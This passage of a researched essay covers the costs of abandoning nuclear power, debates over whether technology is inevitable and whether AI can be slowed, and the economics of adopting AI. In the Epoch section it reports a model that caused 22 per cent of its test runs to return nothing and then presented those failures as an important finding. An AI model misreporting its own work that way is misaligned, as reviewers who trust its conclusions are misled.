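Closing about half of Germany's reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, according to a study by Stephen Jarvis and colleagues that AI Impacts describes. It also caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from avoiding accident risks and waste was about $0.2 billion a year. This estimate is fairly convincing because the researchers studied real plants and what replaced them.

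Lang's worldwide estimate is far more speculative. He calculates that if the world had kept adding 30 GW of nuclear capacity a year after 1985, it would have avoided 4.2 million deaths by 2015. If growth had continued to accelerate as it did from 1960 to 1976, the figure would be 9.5 million. He assumes that coal causes 60 deaths per TWh. With AI Impacts' figure of 25, the lower estimate falls to about 1.7 million. To reach the higher estimate, nuclear power would also have had to replace all the world's coal power by about 2000, which would have been hard even with strong public support.

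Lang also calculates that American reactors would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015, instead of $3,881, if the early learning rate had continued. This calculation extends a trend from small demonstration plants and underpriced contracts over almost half a century. Such large structures probably could not have become that cheap.

AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of the US electricity supply would save $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year. The financial saving depends on the United States being able to build plants at roughly Korean prices. Replacing gas instead would save almost no money but still save about 2,000 lives a year.

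Electricity companies collect almost none of the value of cleaner air unless governments tax pollution or pay for clean power, so a company could choose gas even if nobody feared reactors.

### The revival

AI data centres need a lot of electricity at all hours, and technology companies have become eager to buy nuclear power. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner planned to reopen. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for Duane Arnold, a closed plant in Iowa. By then, regulators had also cleared the way for Palisades, in Michigan, to return to service.

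All three reactors had closed mainly for commercial reasons, so these deals are better evidence that electricity prices have risen than that public fear is vanishing. A company's willingness to associate itself publicly with Three Mile Island is still striking. Reopening a reactor is also much cheaper than building one, and few closed American plants are in good enough condition to reopen.

Google has agreed to buy power from new small reactors that Kairos Power plans to build, and Amazon has invested in another developer, X-energy. A long-term commitment to buy the power reduces the risk of building, but somebody still has to cover the extra cost if construction takes twice as long as planned. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that delays and overruns have repeatedly dashed earlier American hopes for nuclear power.

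According to the Cato Institute, promoters of the previous nuclear revival, in the 2000s, promised reactors for $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt within 48 months. The new Vogtle units cost around $8,000 per kilowatt before interest and took about a decade to build. A similar project in South Carolina collapsed after its owners spent $9 billion. AEI, an American think tank that favours more reactors, points out that Vogtle's second new unit cost less than its first, as would be expected if builders were learning again.

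President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC in May 2025, and his administration wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects that using AI to justify looser rules could expose the public to more radiation. Another serious accident could also revive the opposition the industry has spent decades trying to overcome.

China is building on a much larger scale. It spent a record 161 billion yuan ($23.6 billion) on nuclear construction in 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s Nuclear Power Investment Hits Record in 2025* (2026). CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that China has just under half of the reactors under construction worldwide and aims for 110 GW of capacity by 2030, which would probably put it ahead of the United States.

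Some countries that rejected nuclear power have since moved back toward it. South Korea's government under Moon Jae-in halted two reactors, Shin-Hanul 3 and 4, and the country's regulator approved them under the next government, Energy Central reports. Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow nuclear power again, almost forty years after the first referendum against it. Returning to nuclear power would be harder for Germany because it has been dismantling its reactors. Rising demand can change a government's policy within a few years, but a country that has lost its plants and skilled workers needs much longer to start building again.

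## Does history show real choice about technology, or only delay?

Italy rejected nuclear power for almost forty years and is now preparing to allow it again. The long rejection could support the view that societies choose their technologies, and the reversal could support technological determinism, the view that physics and incentives, not choices, fix which technologies appear and roughly when.

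Determinists disagree about how much is fixed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a weak version in 2014, quoted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless research effectively stops. This version sets no date, so a technology could arrive two centuries late without contradicting it, although the delay would matter enormously to the people who lived and died in between. The date is important for AI because many people who want to slow it down are asking for time to make it safe.

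### What people have slowed down

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". Her essay lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning, fracking, genetically modified food and new recreational drugs. It also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The American drug regulator banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Biologists who had learned to splice DNA also paused some of their experiments in the 1970s, until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California.

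Grace presents these as guesses, and they vary a lot in strength. The strep A ban lasted about three decades. The pause before Asilomar lasted less than a year, and companies were selling genetically engineered insulin by the early 1980s. Some countries banned fracking, while the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer. The list is good evidence that people often slow a technology down, but weaker evidence that they give up much by doing so. For example, doctors could already treat most strep infections with penicillin, so a vaccine maker might not have earned much.

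Penicillin is one of Grace's examples of a technology that arrived late even though nobody opposed it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from the mould until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that fairly minor obstacles can delay even a very valuable technology.

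Fleming tried to purify penicillin but failed because it was unstable, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, and he then sent the mould to anyone who asked, hoping they would do better. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* adds that the instability made people doubt whether penicillin could ever be a medicine. But when an Oxford team with several skilled chemists and biologists took up the problem in 1939, they showed in about a year that penicillin protected infected mice. The team had some newer methods, such as freeze-drying, so a similar effort in 1929 would probably have taken longer, but an eleven-year delay still seems too long to blame on chemistry alone. The case counts against the idea that a technology appears as soon as it becomes possible, though it is not an example of restraint, because nobody chose to go without penicillin.

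### Abandoned bombs and a Soviet network

Matthijs Maas's 2022 essay on untaken paths was an early product of a larger survey. Maas later reported that the survey had grown to about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed much more investigation.

Nuclear weapons are the most impressive example. According to Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden worked towards a bomb for about two decades and stopped in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Only ten states are believed to have built their own bomb, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

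Most of these governments were acting in their own interest. American protection gave West Germany much of the safety that a bomb would have brought. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. South Africa's rulers faced fewer foreign threats by 1990 and were about to lose power. A 1968 treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, gave countries more to lose by building one and reassured each member that its neighbours probably wouldn't either. So governments did change how many countries had the bomb, largely by changing incentives.

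The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes did not delay the first bomb. The United States tested one in July 1945, less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split. The abandoned programmes are therefore a great success if the danger comes from many owners, but they helped very little if a single owner is enough to cause the harm.

Another of Maas's cases is OGAS, a nationwide network of thousands of computer centres that the Soviet cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov proposed in the 1960s for running the planned economy. Ministries fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full plan. This too was not restraint, because nobody was protecting the public from harm. American researchers had already connected the first computers of what became the internet in 1969, and Russians later joined it, so the Soviet decision did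 not prevent computer networks from being built. One government can fail to build a technology for reasons that have little to do with its value, and other countries may still build it.

### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival. These technologies, they say, include AI that can do entire jobs without human help.

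The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. The company benefits if talented people believe that refusing to work there would change nothing. That is a reason to check the evidence carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Their first piece of evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876, so people would still have had telephones if Bell had never been born.

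Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed in isolation. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had been separated from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, wove cotton, used money, built in stone and employed officials to collect taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

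They then turn to apparent counterexamples such as nuclear power, which they argue was easy to forgo because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants produce the same electricity at a similar price. The real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built and kept despite international efforts to stop their spread. Strong encryption also had no substitute. In the 1990s the American government classified it as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials read encrypted messages, but the policy collapsed within about five years as the software spread over the internet. Earlier, Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, and Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries.

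The founders of Mechanize accept that human cloning is a real counterexample, but they don't find it very informative. They argue that a country that cloned its most gifted people would wait decades for any advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation.

By this point they are defending a narrower claim, that people cannot forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though they allow that people may be able to delay or regulate it. This is much easier to defend than the claim that all technologies arrive in a fixed order, and it is the claim that matters most for AI.

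### How often do inventors duplicate each other?

Many scholars agree that simultaneous invention is common. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies find that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Brian Potter's study, excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025), also found simultaneous invention extremely common among major inventions. Potter suggests two reasons. A new possibility such as electricity gives many people similar ideas for using it, and a serious problem such as lamps setting fire to mines attracts many people who have the same materials to work with.

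A long list of independent discoveries does not show how common they are, though. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks at studies that began with all ideas in a field instead of the famous ones. In a survey of 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5 per cent of projects would be beaten before they were finished. In structural biology between 1999 and 2017, more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9 per cent of proteins. Disputes at the American patent office over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of the patents granted.

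These rates imply that many ideas would not soon have found another discoverer. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is p each year, the chance that nobody does so in n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an abandoned idea has a 2 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years is 67 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it is 54 per cent. These figures hold only if the yearly chance stays constant, which it may not. But periods of isolation also suggest that ideas can stay missing for a long time. Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart during the Cold War. When contact improved, an American who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years learned that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

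Important ideas are less likely to stay undiscovered, because more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins in the structural biology data attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that only the main lines of technological development are robust. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, such as penicillin in 1929. Governments and investors already believe advanced AI will be important, so the loss of any one laboratory would probably not delay it much.

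None of this shows what happens when people decide against a technology. Bell and Gray were both trying to build a telephone, and neither the law nor their colleagues discouraged them. Their race shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but a ban or a taboo affects all potential inventors at once. Surveys of significant technologies also leave out anything that nobody built, because a technology has to exist before historians can call it significant.

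### Wheels, llamas and solar panels

The sharpest reply to Mechanize is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025). The title compares the company's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago wants developers to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. He too has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs.

Drago points out that the Aztecs did not use wheels for transport. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on small figures that may have been toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but nobody there used carts. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the llamas' backs. The reply has some force, since Europeans also went without wheelbarrows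 until the Middle Ages, though they had had carts for thousands of years. But a handcart is much less useful than an ox-cart, especially in mountains, so the Incas and Aztecs may not have given up much.

Some other gaps are harder to explain by usefulness. Étienne Fortier-Dubois has mapped more than 1,550 technologies and the connections between them, a project he described in Asterisk. The map confirms that most inventions depend on earlier ones, but an invention may appear more than a thousand years after its prerequisites exist. People had been blowing glass since around the start of the Roman Empire, yet the oldest evidence of an hourglass is from the fourteenth century.

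Drago's strongest modern example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power until they could compete with coal. Without those subsidies, cheap solar panels would probably have arrived much later. Similar decisions may also have affected when AI was developed. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, although it could have kept the work secret, and OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation financed by donors. Drago thinks that such choices brought advanced AI decades closer. That is speculative, because other companies might have made the same discoveries a few years later. Barnett and colleagues note that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years later, in 2022.

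Some critics also object that a single person's decision can redirect history. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, which may have prevented a nuclear war. But he had no influence over whether nuclear weapons existed, so the example is about how people use an existing technology.

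### Which replies answer the narrower claim?

The wheel, the hourglass and the solar panel are all evidence against the idea that technologies arrive in a fixed order at a fixed time. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, a longer survey of the evidence, Matt Clancy similarly argues that policy can have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, although the major ones will tend to show up eventually. But none of these three examples involves people turning down a quick and overwhelming advantage, so they don't refute the narrower claim. Renewable energy suggests a practical way around the problem, which is to develop a good substitute first so that people give up less by refusing the dangerous technology.

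Drago also says that nobody could ever prove Mechanize wrong, because it can take any technology that gets built as confirmation that the advantage was decisive, and explain any that doesn't by saying the advantage was too small or the time too short. The former Wired editor Kevin Kelly, who believes in inevitability, admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proof would require running history more than once. Drago's objection defeats any claim that a technology will come "eventually". The narrower claim can survive only if its defenders estimate the size and speed of the advantage before they know whether people built the technology. Otherwise they can explain away every refusal, as they do with cloning.

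Kulveit makes a different objection. Humanity may become better at acting together, which would make past failures to coordinate a poor guide to the future. This is logically sound, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer shows that governments can learn to cooperate. But companies had reason to support that treaty once they could sell substitutes for CFCs, so it is not an example of everyone refusing a technology that had no substitute.

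Nuclear weapons offer a better answer, even though Mechanize uses them as its main example. Dozens of governments had the chance to pursue a uniquely powerful weapon, and most of them stopped. The narrower claim still holds if it means that somebody will build a technology, but not if it means that every capable country will. Barnett and colleagues need the second reading when they warn that a nation without AI will quickly fall far behind.

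Encryption is stronger evidence for the view that societies can only delay a technology, but it may not apply to every part of AI. An encryption program is small, and anyone can copy it for free. The same is true of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to copy or hide.

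The advantage also has to be real. Grace observes that if a certain kind of AI would probably destroy the people who built it, they would have no more reason to build it than to build any other useless machine. They might still build it by mistake, or because they disagreed about the danger. But then they would be acting on a false belief, which evidence could correct, rather than responding to an economic force.

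Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation. If their company, Mechanize, can hasten it, other people can presumably slow it down. Automation could be worth postponing even if it is inevitable. Grace complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, and argues that even a few years would give researchers time to work on safety and governments a chance to change their minds. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of the case for determinism but says that Mechanize offers almost no argument for its other claim, that the result of full automation will be good.

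### How the evidence gets distorted

Both sides selected their examples. Maas and Grace looked for technologies that people had held back, while Mechanize chose ones that had spread. Maas's and Grace's lists also overlap. Grace took some inspiration from Maas's spreadsheet, so a case on both lists does not count twice.

A total of 160 cases means little without knowing how many tempting technologies people went ahead with. If they went ahead with 1,000, 160 refusals would be about 14 per cent of all decisions, but if they went ahead with 10,000, the share would be less than 2 per cent. The 160 is also uncertain. If only 40 of the candidates were real restraint, because the rest were too expensive or never feasible, and only one refusal in five left any record, the true number would be 200. Nobody knows either fraction, so the total could be far too high or far too low.

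Lost records are a serious problem for early history. Maas's *No True Scotland* describes wooden towers, perhaps 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushan people built in the second century near what is now Peshawar. Lightning burned them down, and nobody knows exactly what they looked like. A technology that a society considered and rejected would leave even less behind. Maas also warns against circular definitions. If historians call a society a civilisation only when it has cities, stone monuments and an army, they will find that every civilisation developed all three.

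The motives for abandoning a weapon are easy to misread. Maas warns that people may wrongly assume the weapon was unworkable. They may also accept a noble explanation too readily. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 in the name of humanity, but his advisers had also concluded that these weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons.

### Masculinity or batteries?

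What a case shows about choice can depend heavily on how it is explained. The early electric car, for example, lost the American market to petrol cars. Maas attributes the delay to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. The obvious alternative explanation is that the batteries were not good enough.

A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours of energy, while a kilogram of the lead-acid batteries of the time held perhaps 25. Even if an engine wasted nine-tenths of the petrol's energy, a kilogram of petrol would have moved a car almost fifty times as far as a kilogram of battery. The desire to go touring was partly cultural, but electric cars were unsuitable for it because their batteries physically stored too little energy.

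The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If batteries were the problem, electric vehicles should have survived wherever journeys were short, and they did. British dairies used them to deliver milk for much of the twentieth century and had no reason to care whether they looked masculine. If image was the problem, electric cars should at least have kept their female customers, whom manufacturers had targeted because the cars did not need cranking by hand. But after Cadillac introduced an electric starter in 1912 that made petrol cars easy to start too, the market for electric cars shrank instead of becoming mostly female. Price also worked against electric cars, since by then an electric roadster cost around $1,750 and a petrol car could be bought for about $650.

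Culture may still have played some part. Short range was one reason people thought of electric cars as suitable for women running errands in town, and that image could have put off even men who never drove far. More buyers might also have meant more money for battery research. But Thomas Edison spent about ten years developing a better car battery without closing the gap with petrol. The lithium-ion batteries in modern electric cars hold about ten times as much energy per kilogram as the old ones, and batteries of that type were first sold in 1991, for portable electronics. Range and price would probably have defeated the electric car whatever its image. And a man who bought a petrol car to look manly was following his own preferences rather than exercising restraint.

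### A fair test

A convincing example of restraint would need to meet four conditions. First, the technology would have greatly benefited the person or government that decided against it, not just the world. Second, no substitute would have provided most of that benefit. Third, the benefit would have come within a few years. Fourth, people able to use the technology would have gone without it for decades.

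| Case | Gain to the decision-maker | Substitute | Speed of gain | Non-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, states that stopped | Large for some | An ally's protection, for many | A few years | Decades |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Moderate | Gas and imported electricity | Slow | Almost 40 years |
| Reflecting sunlight | Modest | Cutting emissions, at much higher cost | Fast | Decades, if feasible |
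| Human cloning | Small | Other fertility treatment | Decades | About 30 years |
| Strep A vaccines | Unclear | Antibiotics | Slow | About 30 years |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons, for some | Fast | Decades, with cheating |
| Strong encryption | Large | None | Fast | None |

The states that gave up nuclear weapons come closest to showing real choice, and Sweden may be the best single case. It was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union, and had the scientists and uranium for a bomb, yet it never built one and had no formal ally until it joined NATO in 2024. But Swedish leaders privately expected American help in a war, and a bomb would have taken money from the rest of their armed forces. South Africa had no protector, but it gave up its weapons when it needed them least.

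The Japanese government's restriction of firearms, another of Maas's cases, is less impressive than its length of about 250 years suggests. The shogunate limited gun production but did not abolish guns, and it had already defeated its rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

So no known case clearly passes all four parts of the test. That supports Mechanize's view, but less strongly than it might seem, because few technologies meet even the first three conditions. Barnett and colleagues name nuclear weapons, encryption, the printing press and industrial machinery as technologies they think people could not hold back. If people refused half of all such technologies, there would still be about a one in sixteen chance that four picked at random had all spread. These four were not picked at random, so they are weaker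 evidence than a random sample would be.

Maas does not expect restraint to be easy for AI. Past projects were easier to stop when profits were far off, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker in AI. Companies can sell each improved model long before they reach the most advanced systems they hope to build, though how much they gain depends on what those models cost to train and run.

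## Is AI cheap enough that cost will not hold it back?

Concorde lost money on most of its routes even though governments had already paid to develop it. The owner of a trained AI model is in a much better position because each additional answer costs very little to produce. But someone also has to pay for whatever else is needed to turn an answer into finished work.

Training a model is a one-off cost, and running it on each task costs little. Each organisation that uses the model also pays for integration, which means connecting it to the organisation's own files and software and changing how staff work. The organisation then pays somebody to check what the model produces.

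Training can cost very little per task if enough people use the model. A hypothetical $1 billion training run adds $10 to the cost of each task if the model performs 100 million tasks, but only 1 cent if it performs 100 billion. Integration and checking do not get cheaper in this way, because each company has to connect the model to its own records and pay its own reviewers.

### When using AI pays

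Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give a simple rule for the costs that recur. Take a task that would occupy a person for one hour. A firm gives it to AI if

p + v × w ≤ w

where p is the cost of computing, including failed attempts, w is the hourly wage, and v is the number of hours somebody spends reviewing and correcting the result until it is acceptable.

Suppose the wage is $60 an hour and the computing costs $5. The AI route costs $20 if review takes 15 minutes, so the firm adopts it, but $62 if review takes 57 minutes, so the firm is better off leaving the whole task to a person. The table also shows what happens if computing becomes 13 times cheaper or review gets faster.

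| Computing | Review time | Total cost with AI | Saving on a $60 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 15 minutes | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| $5.00 | 57 minutes | $62.00 | None |
| $0.38 | 15 minutes | $15.38 | $44.62 |
| $0.38 | 57 minutes | $57.38 | $2.62 |
| $5.00 | 5 minutes | $10.00 | $50.00 |

If a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each task, cutting the price of computing by more than 90% saves less than $5 per task, while cutting the review to five minutes saves $10. Once computing is cheap, most of the remaining cost is human time, so further price cuts by AI companies make little difference.

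Review time depends on how long an answer takes to check and how often it is bad. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and a bad answer means doing it all from scratch. If checking takes ten minutes, AI is worth using as long as at least a quarter of its answers are acceptable. If checking takes 40 minutes, at least three-quarters have to be. So a fairly unreliable model can be worth using on tasks where mistakes are easy to spot, such as writing software that can be checked by running it.

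Esposito and Zhang add that the savings must also cover any fixed cost of integration. If a firm saves $40 per task and spends $200,000 on integration, it needs 5,000 tasks to recover that cost. This takes about five weeks for a firm with 50,000 such tasks a year and ten years for a firm with 500.

### The bakery problem

In an influential early estimate, fixed costs were the main obstacle to automation. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated when American firms would save money by using computer vision, AI that interprets images, for work that people do by eye. The tasks worth automating accounted for only about 23 per cent of the wages paid for such work. In their example of a small bakery, bakers spend roughly 6 per cent of their time checking the quality of ingredients. With five bakers earning $48,000 each, the bakery could save at most about $14,000 a year,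 far less than the cost of building and maintaining a system that spots bad ingredients.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, allowed for firms automating only part of a task. They examined 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and used a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurately each task must be done. Their central observation is that each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. More data and bigger models improve performance by less and less, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good.

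The following figures are invented. A firm pays $100,000 a year in wages for a task, and AI can take over part of it.

| Share of the work AI does | Yearly cost of the AI | Wages still paid | Total for one firm | Total per firm if ten share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $51,000 |
| 80% | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 | $22,500 |
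| 95% | $60,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $15,000 |

A firm on its own does best by automating 80 per cent and keeping people for the rest. Ten firms that share one system do best at 95 per cent. Li and colleagues found both patterns in their estimates. For firms acting separately, about 11 per cent of the pay for visual tasks was worth automating, and most of the saving came from partial automation. When the whole economy shared the development costs, the proportion rose sharply. (The two studies use different methods, so the drop from 23 to 11 per cent does not mean that automation had become less attractive.)

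For many tasks, general-purpose models have made it easier for users to share the cost of one system. A baker can now check a sack of flour by photographing it and using a model that someone else trained, though it isn't clear that this is better than inspecting the flour by eye.

Li and colleagues also argue that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their argument is less convincing if AI keeps getting cheaper. In the invented example, a single firm would still prefer 95 per cent to full automation if every AI cost fell thirteenfold. After a second thirteenfold fall, full automation would cost under $900 a year and be the cheapest option. But the argument could still hold if the last few points of accuracy get cheaper more slowly than the rest.

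### How fast prices are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a new OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a difficult multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

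The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. The decline starts at 66 per cent a quarter and slows to 32 per cent a quarter after two years, which is still a nearly fivefold drop each year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses a different measure of cost per task and puts the overall decline at about thirtyfold in the past year.

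These figures are for exam questions, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI. The figures are also for a fixed level of ability, so anyone who always wants the best model gets more ability over time but not necessarily a lower bill. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's best models, is already too high to justify for many tasks.

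### Do customers care about the price?

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million requests that companies and developers sent to Anthropic's Claude models through their own software in August 2025. Tasks that cost more tended to be more common. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks, yet dominated use.

Programming tasks are long and therefore expensive, but people often use AI for them because the work is valuable. In a comparison of tasks of similar kinds, a task that cost 1 per cent more was 0.29 per cent less common. A price cut of 10 per cent would therefore increase use by only about 3 per cent.

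The sample probably understates how much price matters, because it includes only customers who had already decided to buy Claude and leaves out companies that decided against it because of the price. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its customers care more about quality than price, although it published the underlying data.

If customers always responded this weakly, a thirteenfold fall in price would roughly double use and cut total spending by more than 80 per cent. Spending has risen instead. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) mentions soaring spending on AI coding inside OpenAI. CatalystNeuro argues that cheaper AI leads people to spend more on it in total.

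The two findings are compatible, because Appel and colleagues compared different tasks at a single point in time. Over time, better models also make new tasks possible, and customers give them longer jobs that use far more computing. Customers can even sensibly choose the more expensive model for the same job. Under the adoption rule, a model that costs $20 and needs ten minutes of review is cheaper overall than one that costs $5 and needs half an hour.

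The Anthropic data also contain some evidence about integration. Customers pay for all the text they give Claude, so they have reason to supply only what it needs. Even so, tasks with twice as much input had only about 30 per cent more output. The information needed for a programming task is usually in one place already, but a sales strategy for an important client may depend on things that only the account manager knows, and somebody has to write those down first. Appel and colleagues think that gathering such information may hold companies back more than the limits of the model's abilities do.

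### Physics for three dollars

The cheapest AI work now costs very little. *TheoPhysEval* (Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. One was to rework a known result about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime for four dimensions, which took an author of the original paper about a day. A typical problem would take an expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer.

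OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98 per cent of the final answers right, without hints, at an average cost of under $3. If the expert earned $60 an hour, an eight-hour day's work would cost $480. The price of computing would then barely affect the decision, because by the adoption rule AI would be worth using unless review took more than 7 hours and 57 minutes of that day.

Review was easy in this test because the organisers already had the answers and had chosen problems whose answers were simple to verify. A physicist doing new research has no answer key. But a model that is right 98 per cent of the time needs less checking. If a check costs $60 of somebody's time and catches every error, it is worth doing only when a mistake would cost more than $3,000, since 2 per cent of $3,000 is $60. A wrong number could cost much less than that in a rough draft and far more in the design of a bridge.

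The problems also covered only the part of research that comes after a physicist has chosen a question and turned it into a definite calculation. Ramesh Chandra and colleagues say research still needs human experts for this reason, though they think that may change in the near future.

### Why checking is still expensive

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has tested models on its own everyday work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. It marked the results against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October round, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if it had come from an employee.

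A model that scores 65 per cent may save less than 65 per cent of the work, because somebody has to find the other 35 per cent, and the mistakes can be well hidden. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of its test runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the conclusions might have believed it. Catching the error meant checking the experiment's setup, which takes much longer than checking a number against an answer key.

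In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

When models do improve, the benefit may come suddenly. If a model's work meets 90 per cent of the requirements, someone still has to check it carefully, but if it reliably meets all of them, an occasional spot check might be enough. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

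AI could also do more of the checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well models find errors in research papers that evaluate government policies. The best models caught about 30 per cent of the errors in the test in early 2025 and 99 per cent by July 2026. The lowest cost of catching half of them fell about 90-fold in a year.

If this carries over to other work, v in the adoption rule will fall along with p. It may not carry over fully, because the test covers known types of error, and a business also has to worry about types that nobody has thought to list. A checker that raises many false alarms also creates work for the people who investigate them. Still, it seems unwise to assume that review will always require paying a person to do it.

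### AI's rivals

Supersonic airliners improved, but so did ordinary jets, so the extra cost of flying faster stayed too high. AI's most obvious competitor is a human worker, and wages usually rise. If the computing for a task costs $5 this year and 38 cents next year, while paying a person to do it still costs $60, AI is getting cheaper relative to its competitor in a way that Concorde never did.

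Full automation also competes with two alternatives that do improve. One is a person who uses AI as a tool. Cheaper models make that person more productive, so automating the whole job becomes less urgent. This slows full automation but increases the use of AI.

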